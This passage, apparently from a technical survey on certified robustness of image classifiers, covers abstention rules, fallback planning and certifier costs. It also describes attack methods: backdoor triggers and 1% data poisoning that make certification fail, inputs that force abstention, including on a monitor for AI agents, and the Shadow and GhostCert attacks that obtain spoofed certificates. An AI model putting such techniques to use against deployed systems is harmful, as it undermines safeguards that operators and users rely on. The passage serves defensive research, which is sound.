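The bounds for ε = 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm require certified accuracy at both 36/255 and 72/255, and Hu and colleagues report both for LipNeXt. The CIFAR networks in this table have 512 million parameters and were trained with generated images, while the TinyImageNet network has 256 million and was trained without them. The table's figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Wrong, always answering | Wrong, abstaining | Correct, always answering | Correct, abstaining |
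|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | at most 18.3 | at most 7.3 | at least 81.7 | at least 68.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | at most 44.8 | at most 36.4 | at least 55.2 | at least 39.2 |
| TinyImageNet | at most 65.0 | at most 54.5 | at least 35.0 | at least 25.9 |

On CIFAR-10, abstaining cuts the worst-case share of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and the guaranteed share of correct answers by 13. On the harder datasets, abstaining still allows many wrong answers because the networks make many mistakes even without an attack.

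Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose an abstention costs 1 and a wrong answer costs c, where c is at least 1. For every 100 attacked CIFAR-10 images, always answering costs at most 18.3c. With abstention, at most 7.3 answers are wrong and at most 31.4 images lack a correct answer, so the cost is at most 7.3c + 24.1. Abstaining gives the better worst-case bound when c is above

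(A(0) − A(2ε)) / (A(0) − A(ε)) = 24.1 / 11.0 ≈ 2.2.

The threshold is about 2.9 for CIFAR-100 and 1.9 for TinyImageNet.

Even when nobody attacks, the system withholds some correct answers. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it abstains on the 11.0% that the network classifies correctly but cannot certify, and on up to 7.3% that it misclassifies. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved for a two-class problem that abstaining improves robustness only at the expense of performance on unaltered inputs, however the designer chooses the region in which the classifier abstains.

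### When the bound at 2ε holds

The bound on wrong answers requires only a sound certifier. The bound on correct answers also requires that whenever the certifier succeeds at x for radius 2ε, it succeeds for radius ε at every x′ within ε of x. The prediction is constant within ε of each such x′, but an incomplete certifier might fail to prove it.

- **Lipschitz certifiers** meet this condition. Moving the input by ε lowers the margin by at most Kε, so the certified radius falls by at most ε.
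- **IBP** meets it too. The box of radius ε around x′ lies inside the box of radius 2ε around x, and IBP never turns a smaller box into a wider range. The lower bound on the margin therefore cannot be worse at x′.
- **Complete certifiers** meet it if they have enough time. With a time limit, an attacker may find an x′ at which the certifier runs out of time.
- **Randomized smoothing** meets it up to sampling error. Moving the input by ε lowers σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ε if p_A is the true vote share. But the certifier estimates this share from new noisy copies, and an unlucky sample can make it fail.

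CROWN does not always meet the condition, because it may use a worse slope for a smaller box. Suppose a network has one input and its margin is ReLU(x) + 0.2. At x = −0.5 with radius 2, the ReLU's input ranges from −2.5 to 1.5. CROWN uses a slope of 0 and gets a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin, which certifies the input. An attacker with ε = 1 can move the input to 0.5. With radius 1, the range is then −0.5 to 1.5, so CROWN uses a slope of 1 and the bound drops to −0.3. The system abstains, although the margin is at least 0.2 for every input.

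IBP gives a bound of 0.2 at both points. An operator who uses CROWN can therefore also accept IBP certificates, and measure A(2ε) with IBP to get a figure that holds under attack.

### Abstaining because a vote is close

For a smoothed classifier, PREDICT also abstains, but only when it has too few noisy copies of the received input to tell which class leads the vote. When it does answer, the answer is reliable for the received input, but the original input may have had a different class.

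To apply the abstention rule to a smoothed classifier, the operator runs CERTIFY on the received input and answers only if the returned radius is at least ε, the farthest the attacker may have moved the input. Suppose σ = 0.5 and class A has a true vote share of 60% at the received input. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT will almost always return A, but the certified radius cannot exceed 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.13. If ε = 0.25, the system has to abstain, and more copies would not change that.

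### Detecting an attack is almost as hard as resisting it

Many researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples without proving that their detectors work. For example, *Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a detector that classifies an image before and after denoising and rejects it if the two answers differ. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust within a given radius can be turned into a classifier robust within half that radius, if computing time doesn't matter.

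A detector here is a classifier that may also abstain, written ⊥. It is robust at ε on an input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, returns either the correct class or ⊥. Because it must classify x itself correctly, a detector that rejects every input is not robust.

From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never abstains. On a received input x′, the classifier works as follows:

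1. Run the detector on x′. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector does not reject, and return the detector's class for it.
3. If there is none, return a random class.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on the original input x, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x′. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′ and so within ε of x, where the detector returns only the correct class or ⊥. Since the detector accepts the input found, the answer is the correct class. The argument resembles one from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

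The construction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector returns the class of x′ if the classifier gives the same class everywhere within ε/2 of x′, and rejects x′ otherwise. If the attacker moved x by at most ε to get x′, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives the correct class at the midpoint because it is robust around x, so any class the detector returns for x′ must also be correct. This conversion lowers clean accuracy because the detector also rejects original inputs around which the classifier is not robust.

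Both constructions require searching a whole ball, which is usually impractical for a neural network. A certifier makes the reverse construction practical but causes some unnecessary rejections. The result is the abstention rule with a check at half the attacker's radius.

The same midpoint argument covers other check radii. If an attacker can move inputs by up to δ and the system checks at a radius r no larger than δ, wrong answers are at most 1 − A(δ − r). Correct answers are at least A(δ + r) for certifiers whose certified radius falls by no more than the distance moved, such as Lipschitz certifiers. For the CIFAR-10 network and δ = 72/255, this gives:

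| Check radius r | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answering) | at most 31.4% | at least 68.6% |
| 36/255 | at most 18.3% | at least 55.8% |
| 72/255 | at most 7.3% | at least A(144/255) |

With the smaller check, an answer can differ from the network's answer on the original, which the check at the full radius rules out.

### Implausible claims for detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to judge 14 published detectors that came without proofs. For each, he worked out the share of inputs on which the detector was supposedly robust at ε, then compared it with the best known robust accuracy of a classifier at ε/2. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added the share of ordinary inputs rejected, the share of attacks missed and the clean error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. This can count an input twice, so the real claims may be even stronger. Some of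 the comparisons are:

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Detector's claim at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any known, though none of the papers claimed to have found one. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not try to evade them. One paper claimed that its detector for handwritten digits was robust at an ℓ2 radius of 8.9. That radius is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can replace one digit with another without exceeding it.

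The reduction does not prove any of these claims false, because the classifier it constructs is extremely slow, and perhaps slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a shortage of data rather than computation. For instance, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so a lack of computation doesn't seem to explain its lower robust accuracy on new images. The construction also uses its unlimited computation only when classifying an input, not to train a better network. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the claims, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

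The reduction also extends limits on classifiers to detectors. In the earlier dataset with one strong and 10,000 weak features, the 19% limit for classifiers with 99% clean accuracy applied to attacks of size 0.06. The same limit therefore applies to detectors with 99% clean accuracy for attacks of size 0.12.

### Training with an abstain class

A network can also learn when to abstain. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, added an output a for an abstain class and trained the network so that every input in the ball around a training example gets either the correct class or a. To verify a test input with label y, a certifier has to show, for each wrong class k, that

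max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

throughout the ball, where z is the list of scores. The correct class and the abstain class can each lose to k in some places, as long as they don't both lose in the same place.

For example, suppose that a hidden unit h can take any value from 0 to 1 in the ball, and that z_y − z_k = 4h − 1 and z_a − z_k = 2 − 4h. The correct class scores below k when h = 0, and the abstain class scores below k when h = 1. But the average of the two differences is always 0.5, so at least one of them is positive and the network never outputs k. More generally, any weighted average of the differences is a lower bound on their maximum. IBP can bound this average from below, so the certifier searches for the weights that give the largest lower bound.

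The training loss has three parts:

L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_clean.

L_robust is the usual worst-case loss, and L_clean is the loss on unaltered inputs. L_abstain is the maximum over the ball of the smaller of two losses, one with the correct class as the target and one with the abstain class as the target. Training replaces L_robust and L_abstain with upper bounds from IBP.

In a GloRo network, any answer other than ⊥ is also a certificate for the input received. But with a learned abstain class, the proof covers the ball around a labelled test input. An ordinary class returned in deployment therefore has no certificate, and the operator has only the average result from the test set.

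Tramèr's comparison of certified methods on CIFAR-10 agrees closely with the factor of two. The detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 37% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, counting abstentions under attack as successes. A certified classifier from 2020 reached 39% and 33% at half those radii. Tramèr puts less weight on this comparison because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. SortNet never abstains, yet its certified accuracy at the full 8/255 is higher than all of these figures, so a better architecture can matter more than an abstain class.

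*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to several abstain classes, since one class may not capture every kind of altered image. A network could do the same with an extra layer that merges several outputs into a single abstain class, but the extra layer loosens the IBP bounds. In a test with 400 points, IBP failed to verify 13 points for a two-layer network with two abstain classes and 21 for the equivalent three-layer network.

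On CIFAR-10, a shallow network did best with four abstain classes and worse with ten than with one, because several classes came to capture the same altered images and the others went almost unused. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this by penalizing any abstain class whose average weight in the certifier's bound falls below a threshold. With the penalty, results barely changed as the number of abstain classes rose above four. They report that certified accuracy was more than five points higher than with a single abstain class on CIFAR-10, and more than two points higher on handwritten digits.

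The abstain class also has a cost in clean accuracy. These are their results for handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, where the last column gives the success rate of one attack, PGD, and not a certified bound:

| Training | Clean error | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2.91% | 11.35% |
| IBP | 2.27% | 6.68% |
| One abstain class | 4.74% | 4.15% |
| Several abstain classes | 4.97% | 3.91% |

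Compared with IBP, using several abstain classes lowered the attack's success rate by 2.8 points and raised the clean error rate by 2.7 points. Applying the abstention rule to the IBP network would limit wrong answers to 2.27% under any attack within the radius, but at a radius of 0.4 the rule would be useless against an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service. With pixels from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 can turn any image into a faint grey one with all its pixels between 0.4 and 0.6. All such images are within 0.2 of one another. If the network is robust at 0.4 on even one 3 and one 7, it gives their grey versions different classes, and both versions lie inside the ball around every such grey image. A sound certifier must then fail on all the grey images, so the attacker can make the system abstain on every input.

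## Running a classifier that abstains

Operators of a classifier that abstains must run a certifier on every query and handle every input the classifier refuses. They can reduce the computation for certification by accepting a weaker guarantee. Refusals are harder to control because attackers can cause them.

### Cost per query

The table compares the work for one query, where a pass is one run of the network on one input.

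| Certifier | Work per query | Feasible live? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1 pass | Yes |
| IBP | About 3 passes | Yes |
| CROWN | More than IBP, but fixed for a given network | For small networks |
| Randomized smoothing | 1,000 to 100,000 passes | If users can wait seconds or minutes |
| Complete verification | Seconds to more than 1,000 seconds | Rarely |

IBP needs one pass for the prediction and the equivalent of two for the bounds. According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with smoothing takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, using 100,000 noisy copies per image. That is about 108 seconds per image, or 1.1 milliseconds per pass. At this speed, a service handling 100 queries per second would need less than one GPU for a Lipschitz check, more than 200 for smoothing with 2,000 copies and almost 11,000 for smoothing with 100,000.

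The abstention rule often needs far fewer copies, because it only has to establish that the certified radius is at least ε. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.14, the winning class needs a vote share of at least Φ(0.28), or 61%. Once separate copies have suggested a class, 27 votes out of 30 are enough to prove this with an error probability of 0.0005. An operator who allows a total error probability of 0.001 can therefore allot half of it to a round of 30 copies and the other half to a larger round for the images still undecided. Images near the threshold need many more copies. If the true share is 63%, even 5,000 copies will usually be too few to prove that it is above 61%.

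Smoothing is even harder to run on small devices, because they cannot process many noisy copies of an input in parallel. Lin and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 494 times with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing on devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, but the method's bound applies to an approximation of the vote, not the vote itself.

### A proxy for the smoothing certificate

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes ProxC, which replaces the smoothing certificate with a score from a single noisy copy of the input. The score is the probability that the network assigns to the predicted class, and ProxC approves the prediction if it is above a threshold t.

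The threshold comes from *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that uses a sample of inputs to keep the average rate of a chosen error on future inputs below a limit. Here the error is a false approval, in which ProxC approves an input although the attacker has changed its predicted class. Let τ be the highest acceptable rate of false approvals. Calibration takes four steps:

1. Collect n unlabelled inputs from the source that the system will serve, leaving out the network's training data.
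2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each. Only the inputs that it refuses can lead to false approvals.
3. Add noise to each input once and record its score.
4. Choose the smallest t for which (1 + k)/(n + 1) ≤ τ′, where k is the number of refused inputs with a score above t.

The limit τ′ is stricter than τ because calibration uses unaltered inputs, whereas an attacker can push scores up:

τ′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − ε/σ).

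This is the half-space argument from randomized smoothing, applied to approvals instead of votes. If a noisy copy of the original passes the threshold with probability β, moving the input by ε can raise this probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + ε/σ). This bound is concave in β, so it also holds for averages over inputs. For τ = 5%, ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, τ′ is 2.7%. With 500 calibration inputs, at most 12 of the refused ones may score above t.

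In deployment, the system chooses a class by majority vote over 50 noisy copies. It then draws one more copy and answers if the score is above t, for a total of 51 passes. These are the results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.14:

| Method | Inputs approved | Approved and correct | Passes per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 51 |
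| ProxC, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | not reported | 829 |

The reported false approval rate of 2.29% is the share of all test inputs that ProxC approved and smoothing refused, which is why the last row exceeds the first by exactly 2.29 points. As a share of ProxC's approvals, it is 4.1%. The rate overstates how many approved predictions an attacker could change, because smoothing also refuses many inputs whose prediction no attacker could change. But these test inputs were unaltered, and by the formula above, an attack could raise the rate from 2.29% to as much as 4.3%, still below the 5% limit. When the researchers attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to break smoothing, the measured rate stayed below 2%, although a stronger attack might produce a higher one.

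The method works best at small radii. At ε = 0.5, ProxC approves 29.0% of the images, while smoothing approves 54.7%. At ε = 0.75, τ′ falls to 0.08%, so calibration needs about 1,200 inputs before ProxC can approve anything. One variant uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input to estimate the risk more precisely. With a vision transformer, this variant approved 38.9% of images at ε = 0.75 without any extra work per query. Another variant takes both the class and the score from the same noisy copy, so it needs only one pass. Its guarantee applies to a randomized prediction, which can differ between submissions of the same input.

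Falling back on smoothing when ProxC rejects an input saves much less than using ProxC alone. The estimate of 829 passes assumes that ProxC rejects 39.9% of inputs, but an approval rate of 56.11% implies 43.9%, which would give 907 passes. The saving is a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 at ε = 0.14 and only 1.3 at ε = 0.5. Early stopping keeps the guarantee for each input, and it made ordinary smoothing about five times as fast in an ImageNet test, though with far more copies. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who would run the full certificate on rejected inputs.

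### What a marginal guarantee gives up

Smoothing's guarantee is pointwise, so its error probability α applies even to an input that an attacker has invented. ProxC's guarantee is marginal and only limits false approvals to a share τ of future inputs on average. It allows an attacker to alter those inputs but assumes that the attacker does not choose which originals the system receives. Someone who finds one image that ProxC wrongly approves can therefore submit it repeatedly, and the average over ordinary inputs does not limit how often this will succeed.

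Retrying also helps an attacker more against a threshold than against a smoothing certificate. If an altered image has a 5% chance of passing the threshold on each attempt, with new noise each time, the chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts is 64%. For a smoothing certificate with α = 0.001, that chance is at most 2%.

Even without such attackers, the errors are unevenly distributed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.12, smoothing had not certified 12% of the cat and deer images that ProxC approved, against 3.8% of the ships. The false approval rate was also higher for low scores. It was 10 to 11% for scores between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1% for the top tenth of scores. An operator could set a separate threshold for each class, which takes more calibration data, or run the full certificate on approvals with low scores.

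The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the false approval rate had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across sets of 100 inputs and 0.8 points across sets of 500. If the ordinary inputs change, for example because they come from a new camera, the operator has to calibrate again by computing the full certificate on a few hundred recent inputs, which don't need labels.

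ProxC suits tasks that can tolerate a few errors, such as monitoring the robustness of a large image collection. It is a poor fit for a login system, where an attacker chooses the inputs and needs to succeed only once. Where a pointwise guarantee is essential and speed matters, a Lipschitz network is the obvious alternative. One such network, LipNeXt, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet, compared with 48.53% for ProxC at nearly the same radius.

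### What happens to refused inputs

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide the options into two groups. Some fallbacks always give an answer, but a less accurate one. Examples are a set of hand-written rules, a simpler network or a fixed default answer. If a is the share of inputs refused, the system's average accuracy is

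(1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback,

where u_model is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it answers and u_fallback is the fallback's accuracy on the others. With 95% for the classifier and 60% for the fallback, the system is 91.5% accurate when it refuses a tenth of its inputs and 64% accurate when it refuses nine tenths. The fallback's accuracy has to come from a test on refused inputs, which are often harder than average.

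Other fallbacks preserve accuracy but cost more or delay the answer. The system can run a slower, more precise certifier, ask a person, or do nothing, as when a login system denies access. The average cost per query is

c_model + a · c_fallback.

A person takes at least seconds where a network takes milliseconds, so human review can take up most of the total time even when a is small. But a person is unlikely to be misled by changes too small to see, which is an advantage over a second network. Doing nothing takes little time but is not always safe. For example, a car that stops when it cannot certify its reading of a road sign may be safe in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

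### Handing over to a second network

Many operators would like to send refused inputs to an ordinary network, which is usually more accurate than a certified one. This helps when nobody attacks, but under attack it gives a weaker guarantee than letting the certified network answer everything. An attacker can change an input just enough that the certified network refuses it, and the unprotected network then answers. Only inputs that the certified network classifies correctly and certifies at 2ε are safe from this. For the best LipNeXt model on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, this guarantees that at least 68.6% of answers are correct, compared with at least 81.7% if the certified network answers everything.

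Using a second certified network does not fully solve the problem either. A *cascade* tries several certified classifiers in order and returns the first certified answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that a cascade's certificates can be false even if each member's certifier is sound. Suppose that inputs are single numbers and ε = 0.5. The first classifier answers A above 0 and B otherwise, and the second always answers B. At 0.6 the first classifier certifies A. At 0.2 the boundary is too close for it to certify an answer, so the second classifier certifies B. The two inputs are only 0.4 apart but get different answers, so both of the cascade's certificates are false.

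Each certificate still holds for the classifier that issued it, since the second classifier answers B at both points. But the attacker can influence which classifier answers. If two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of unaltered inputs, with no overlap, a cascade of them can be wrong on up to 20% under attack.

A system that chooses between networks can be certified only if the choice is also robust. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined a certified network, an accurate ordinary network and a selector that chooses between them. An answer is certified only if, throughout the perturbation ball, the selector provably chooses the certified network and that network provably predicts the same class. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the combination had 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. AD-CERT, a single certified network from 2026, has lower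 clean accuracy (79.2%) but much higher certified accuracy (65.1%).

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, built the same design, called ACES, from smoothed classifiers. Their selector measures how widely the certified network spreads its probability over the classes, and uses that network only if the spread is below a threshold θ. The system works as follows:

1. Run CERTIFY on the selector and on the certified network, each with an error probability of α/2.
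2. If the selector provably chooses the certified network, return that network's class and the smaller of the two radii.
3. If the selector provably chooses the ordinary network, return that network's class with a radius of 0.
4. If the selector's vote is too close, return a class only if both networks agree, again with a radius of 0. Otherwise abstain.

On 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5, the threshold had this effect:

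| θ | Sent to the certified network | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

An operator can change θ at any time without retraining. At θ = 0.1, the system loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy and gains certificates for about a third of all images. More than half of the answers still have a radius of 0, so every answer has to come with its radius so that users can tell guaranteed answers from unprotected ones. The design is also slow. Horváth and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on one GPU for the 500 images, or nearly three minutes each, although this included measuring accuracy and trying more than 100 thresholds.

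### Attacks that cause refusals

Security specialists distinguish integrity attacks, which change a system's output, from availability attacks, which make the system less useful. A certifier protects against integrity attacks but can make availability attacks easier. Leino and colleagues showed that small changes to an input can force a certified classifier to abstain. Other systems that abstain have the same weakness. In *ConfGuard* (2026), altered sensor readings made a monitor for AI maintenance agents abstain on 96.1% of queries.

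Complete verifiers have a further weakness, because their running time depends on the input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys attacks that use up a system's computing time while often leaving its predictions unchanged, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss them. A time limit caps the computing time spent on each query, but the classifier then abstains on every query that reaches the limit.

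Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker can also prepare refusals before deployment, by planting a *backdoor* during training. The network behaves normally until an input contains a pattern, called a trigger, that the attacker knows. Ordinary backdoors then cause a chosen wrong answer, whereas this one makes certification fail. They tested two kinds of attacker. One supplies the finished network, and the other can only add poisoned examples amounting to 1% of the training data. The table gives the share of predictions that the certifier refused, for ℓ∞ radii:

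| Task and radius | Victim's training | Attacker controls | Refused, no trigger | Refused, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.02 | Ordinary | 1% extra data | 13.4% | 84.4% |
| Digits, 0.02 | Certified | 1% extra data | 2.8% | 66.2% |
| Digits, 0.05 | Certified | 1% extra data | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Traffic signs, 0.01 | Certified | 1% extra data | 26.5% | 67.8% |
| Digits, 0.05 | None (bought the network) | All training | 5.9% | 100% |

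Tests on ordinary images would not reveal the attack, because the attacked networks' accuracy and certified shares on those images stayed close to those of clean networks. In the last row, the network classified 98.6% of triggered images correctly, but the certifier could prove none of those predictions robust. The third row is an exception in that certified training at the larger radius kept refusals low, but many of the certified answers to triggered images were wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that such training rewards robust predictions so strongly that the network makes them even when the labels are random.

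These attacks do not make a certificate false, because the trigger changes some pixels by much more than ε, the largest change the certificate covers. The networks were small, with four or five layers in most tests, and the certifiers used linear relaxation. Lorenz and colleagues expect similar backdoors to work against randomized smoothing but did not test this.

They tried three defences designed for ordinary backdoors, on a digit classifier with ordinary training:

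- **Fine-pruning** removes units that are rarely active on clean data and then retrains the network briefly. After it had removed three quarters of the units in one layer, the certified share of triggered images rose from 15.6% to 38.0%. For clean images it was 90.8%.
- **Neural Cleanse** looks for a class that small changes can reach unusually easily from every other class. It found nothing, because this backdoor does not favour any class.
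- **Trojan network detection** looks for unusually strong responses to artificial inputs. It failed for a similar reason, since the responses changed by similar amounts for all classes.

A more direct check is to compare refusal rates in deployment with those on the test set, but this reveals the problem only after the attack has begun. Checking where the training data and the network came from can help earlier, though even that assumes an honest operator. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes how a model's owner could deliberately lower the model's confidence on certain inputs, denying service to certain people while appearing cautious.

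### Planning fallback capacity

An operator can use the refusal rate on a test set to estimate how much fallback capacity an ordinary day requires. Lorenz and colleagues advise planning for the full load instead, because an attacker may be able to trigger the fallback on every input. Whether that is necessary depends on what attackers can do.

If attackers can only alter other people's inputs by up to ε, a system with a Lipschitz certifier refuses at most the share of inputs it cannot certify at 2ε. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, this share is at most 31.4%, compared with at most 18.3% refused without an attack. But attackers who submit their own inputs can choose ones the system always refuses, and a backdoor trigger can change an input by more than ε.

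Suppose this model serves 10,000 queries per hour and a reviewer can handle 120 refused images per hour:

| Situation | Refusals per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | up to 1,830 | 16 |
| Attacker alters every input by up to ε | up to 3,140 | 27 |
| No alterations, but 5,000 extra hostile queries | up to 6,830 | 57 |
| Every input contains a trigger | up to 10,000 | 84 |

Staffing for the average load leaves almost no spare capacity to clear a backlog. Sixteen reviewers can handle 1,920 images per hour. If the second situation lasts eight hours, a backlog of up to 9,760 images builds up. Afterwards, the reviewers can handle only 90 more images per hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes about 108 hours. Twenty-seven reviewers would prevent the backlog.

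Limiting how many refused inputs each account can send to review makes the third situation harder for an attacker, who then needs many accounts. An alarm also helps because, as *ConfGuard* points out, forced abstention is easy to notice. With 10,000 independent queries per hour and a normal refusal rate of 18.3%, the hourly count has a standard deviation of about 39, so a rise to 20%, or 170 extra refusals, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. It could still have a harmless cause, such as a change in the kind of images users submit.

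An operator also has to decide in advance what happens when the fallback is full. To keep the guarantee on its answers, the system has to go on refusing inputs it can't certify, and some users will have to wait or go without an answer. If it instead released uncertified answers until the queue was shorter, an attacker could flood it with inputs that it refuses, then send an adversarial example that the certificate check would have stopped.

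## What a valid certificate does not rule out

A system that answers only when its certifier succeeds can still give wrong answers, even if every proof is correct. The network may misclassify the original input, or the attacker's change may put the original outside the certified ball. Such a change may be larger than ε, small only in a different norm, or of a kind that norms measure badly, such as a rotation.

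### Errors on the original input

In the ImageNet test of smoothing described earlier, about one in five certified answers was wrong although nobody had altered the images.

A classifier with a large certified radius can still make such errors, as the constant classifier described earlier does. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) use a similar classifier in *Position*, a critique of how researchers present certification, to show that a certificate can be uninformative.

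For ordinary inputs to a well-trained network, a certificate is still some evidence that the answer is correct. Mangal and colleagues cite research in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. But this is only a correlation, and an attacker can look for inputs where the network is locally robust but wrong.

### Certified answers far from the original

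The toy network correctly predicts A at (1, 0.5). Suppose that ε = 0.2 and an attacker moves this input to (0.25, 0.25). There the network predicts B with a margin of 0.5, and dividing by the Lipschitz constant of 2 gives a certified radius of 0.25. This exceeds ε, so the check succeeds and the system returns B. The proof is correct, because the network predicts B everywhere within 0.2 of the received input, but the original input is 0.79 away.

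A certificate forces the attacker to make a larger change. If the original input has a certified radius of R for one class and the altered input has a certified radius of r for another, the attacker must have moved the input by at least R + r. The certified balls around them cannot overlap, because an input in both would have to be assigned both classes. The attack can still succeed if nobody would notice a change of that size.

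*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that large changes to images can be hard to notice. Its Shadow Attack does not limit the size of the change, but favours smooth changes that leave the colour balance almost intact, so the result looks like a difference in lighting. The attack also searches for images for which the classifier scores the wrong class well above the others. The paper calls the resulting certificates "spoofed", but acknowledges that each one is technically correct.

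Against smoothed classifiers, the attack found a wrong answer for every test image on which the classifier did not abstain. These are the average certified radii:

| Dataset | σ | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
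| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii than ordinary ones at every noise level, so requiring a larger radius would probably have rejected more ordinary images than attacked ones. On ImageNet, the attacked images had smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. The attack may have been weaker there because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes.

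They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the larger networks correctly classified and certified 28.8% of ordinary images on average. The same networks certified a wrong class for 32.7% of attacked images. The results at 2/255 are harder to interpret because the paper's table implies an attack success rate of about half, but its text gives roughly 15%.

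*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) tests whether much smaller changes are enough. Its attack, GhostCert, alters only the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier and limits the ℓ2 size of the change to between 2 and 10. Vo, Haq and colleagues tested it on three smoothed ImageNet defences, with 100 correctly classified and certified images in each setting.

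- **Single network.** GhostCert succeeded more often than the Shadow Attack at every noise level. In one example, the original image had a radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong class with a change of size 13.28, and GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of size 4.
- **Ensemble of three networks.** At σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a wrong answer for almost all images, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong class, the rates were over 80% and just over 20%.
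- **DensePure**, which combines a diffusion denoiser with a transformer. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change. Vo and colleagues still consider this the most effective of the three defences.

For untargeted attacks, these rates count any wrong answer, however small its certified radius, so they overstate how many attacks would pass a check at a large ε. Failed attacks could still do harm by making the classifier abstain. In one targeted setting, changes of size 2 made it abstain on 84% of images.

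Vo and colleagues also asked people to compare images from the two attacks, and they chose GhostCert's as more natural 58% to 74% of the time. This shows that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous than the Shadow Attack's, though they may still be visible. A change of size 4, twice the largest ImageNet radius in the smoothing results above, would alter each number in a 224-by-224 image by less than three brightness steps if it were spread evenly. The certified balls are therefore much smaller than the set of changes that people might overlook.

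### Attackers who use another norm

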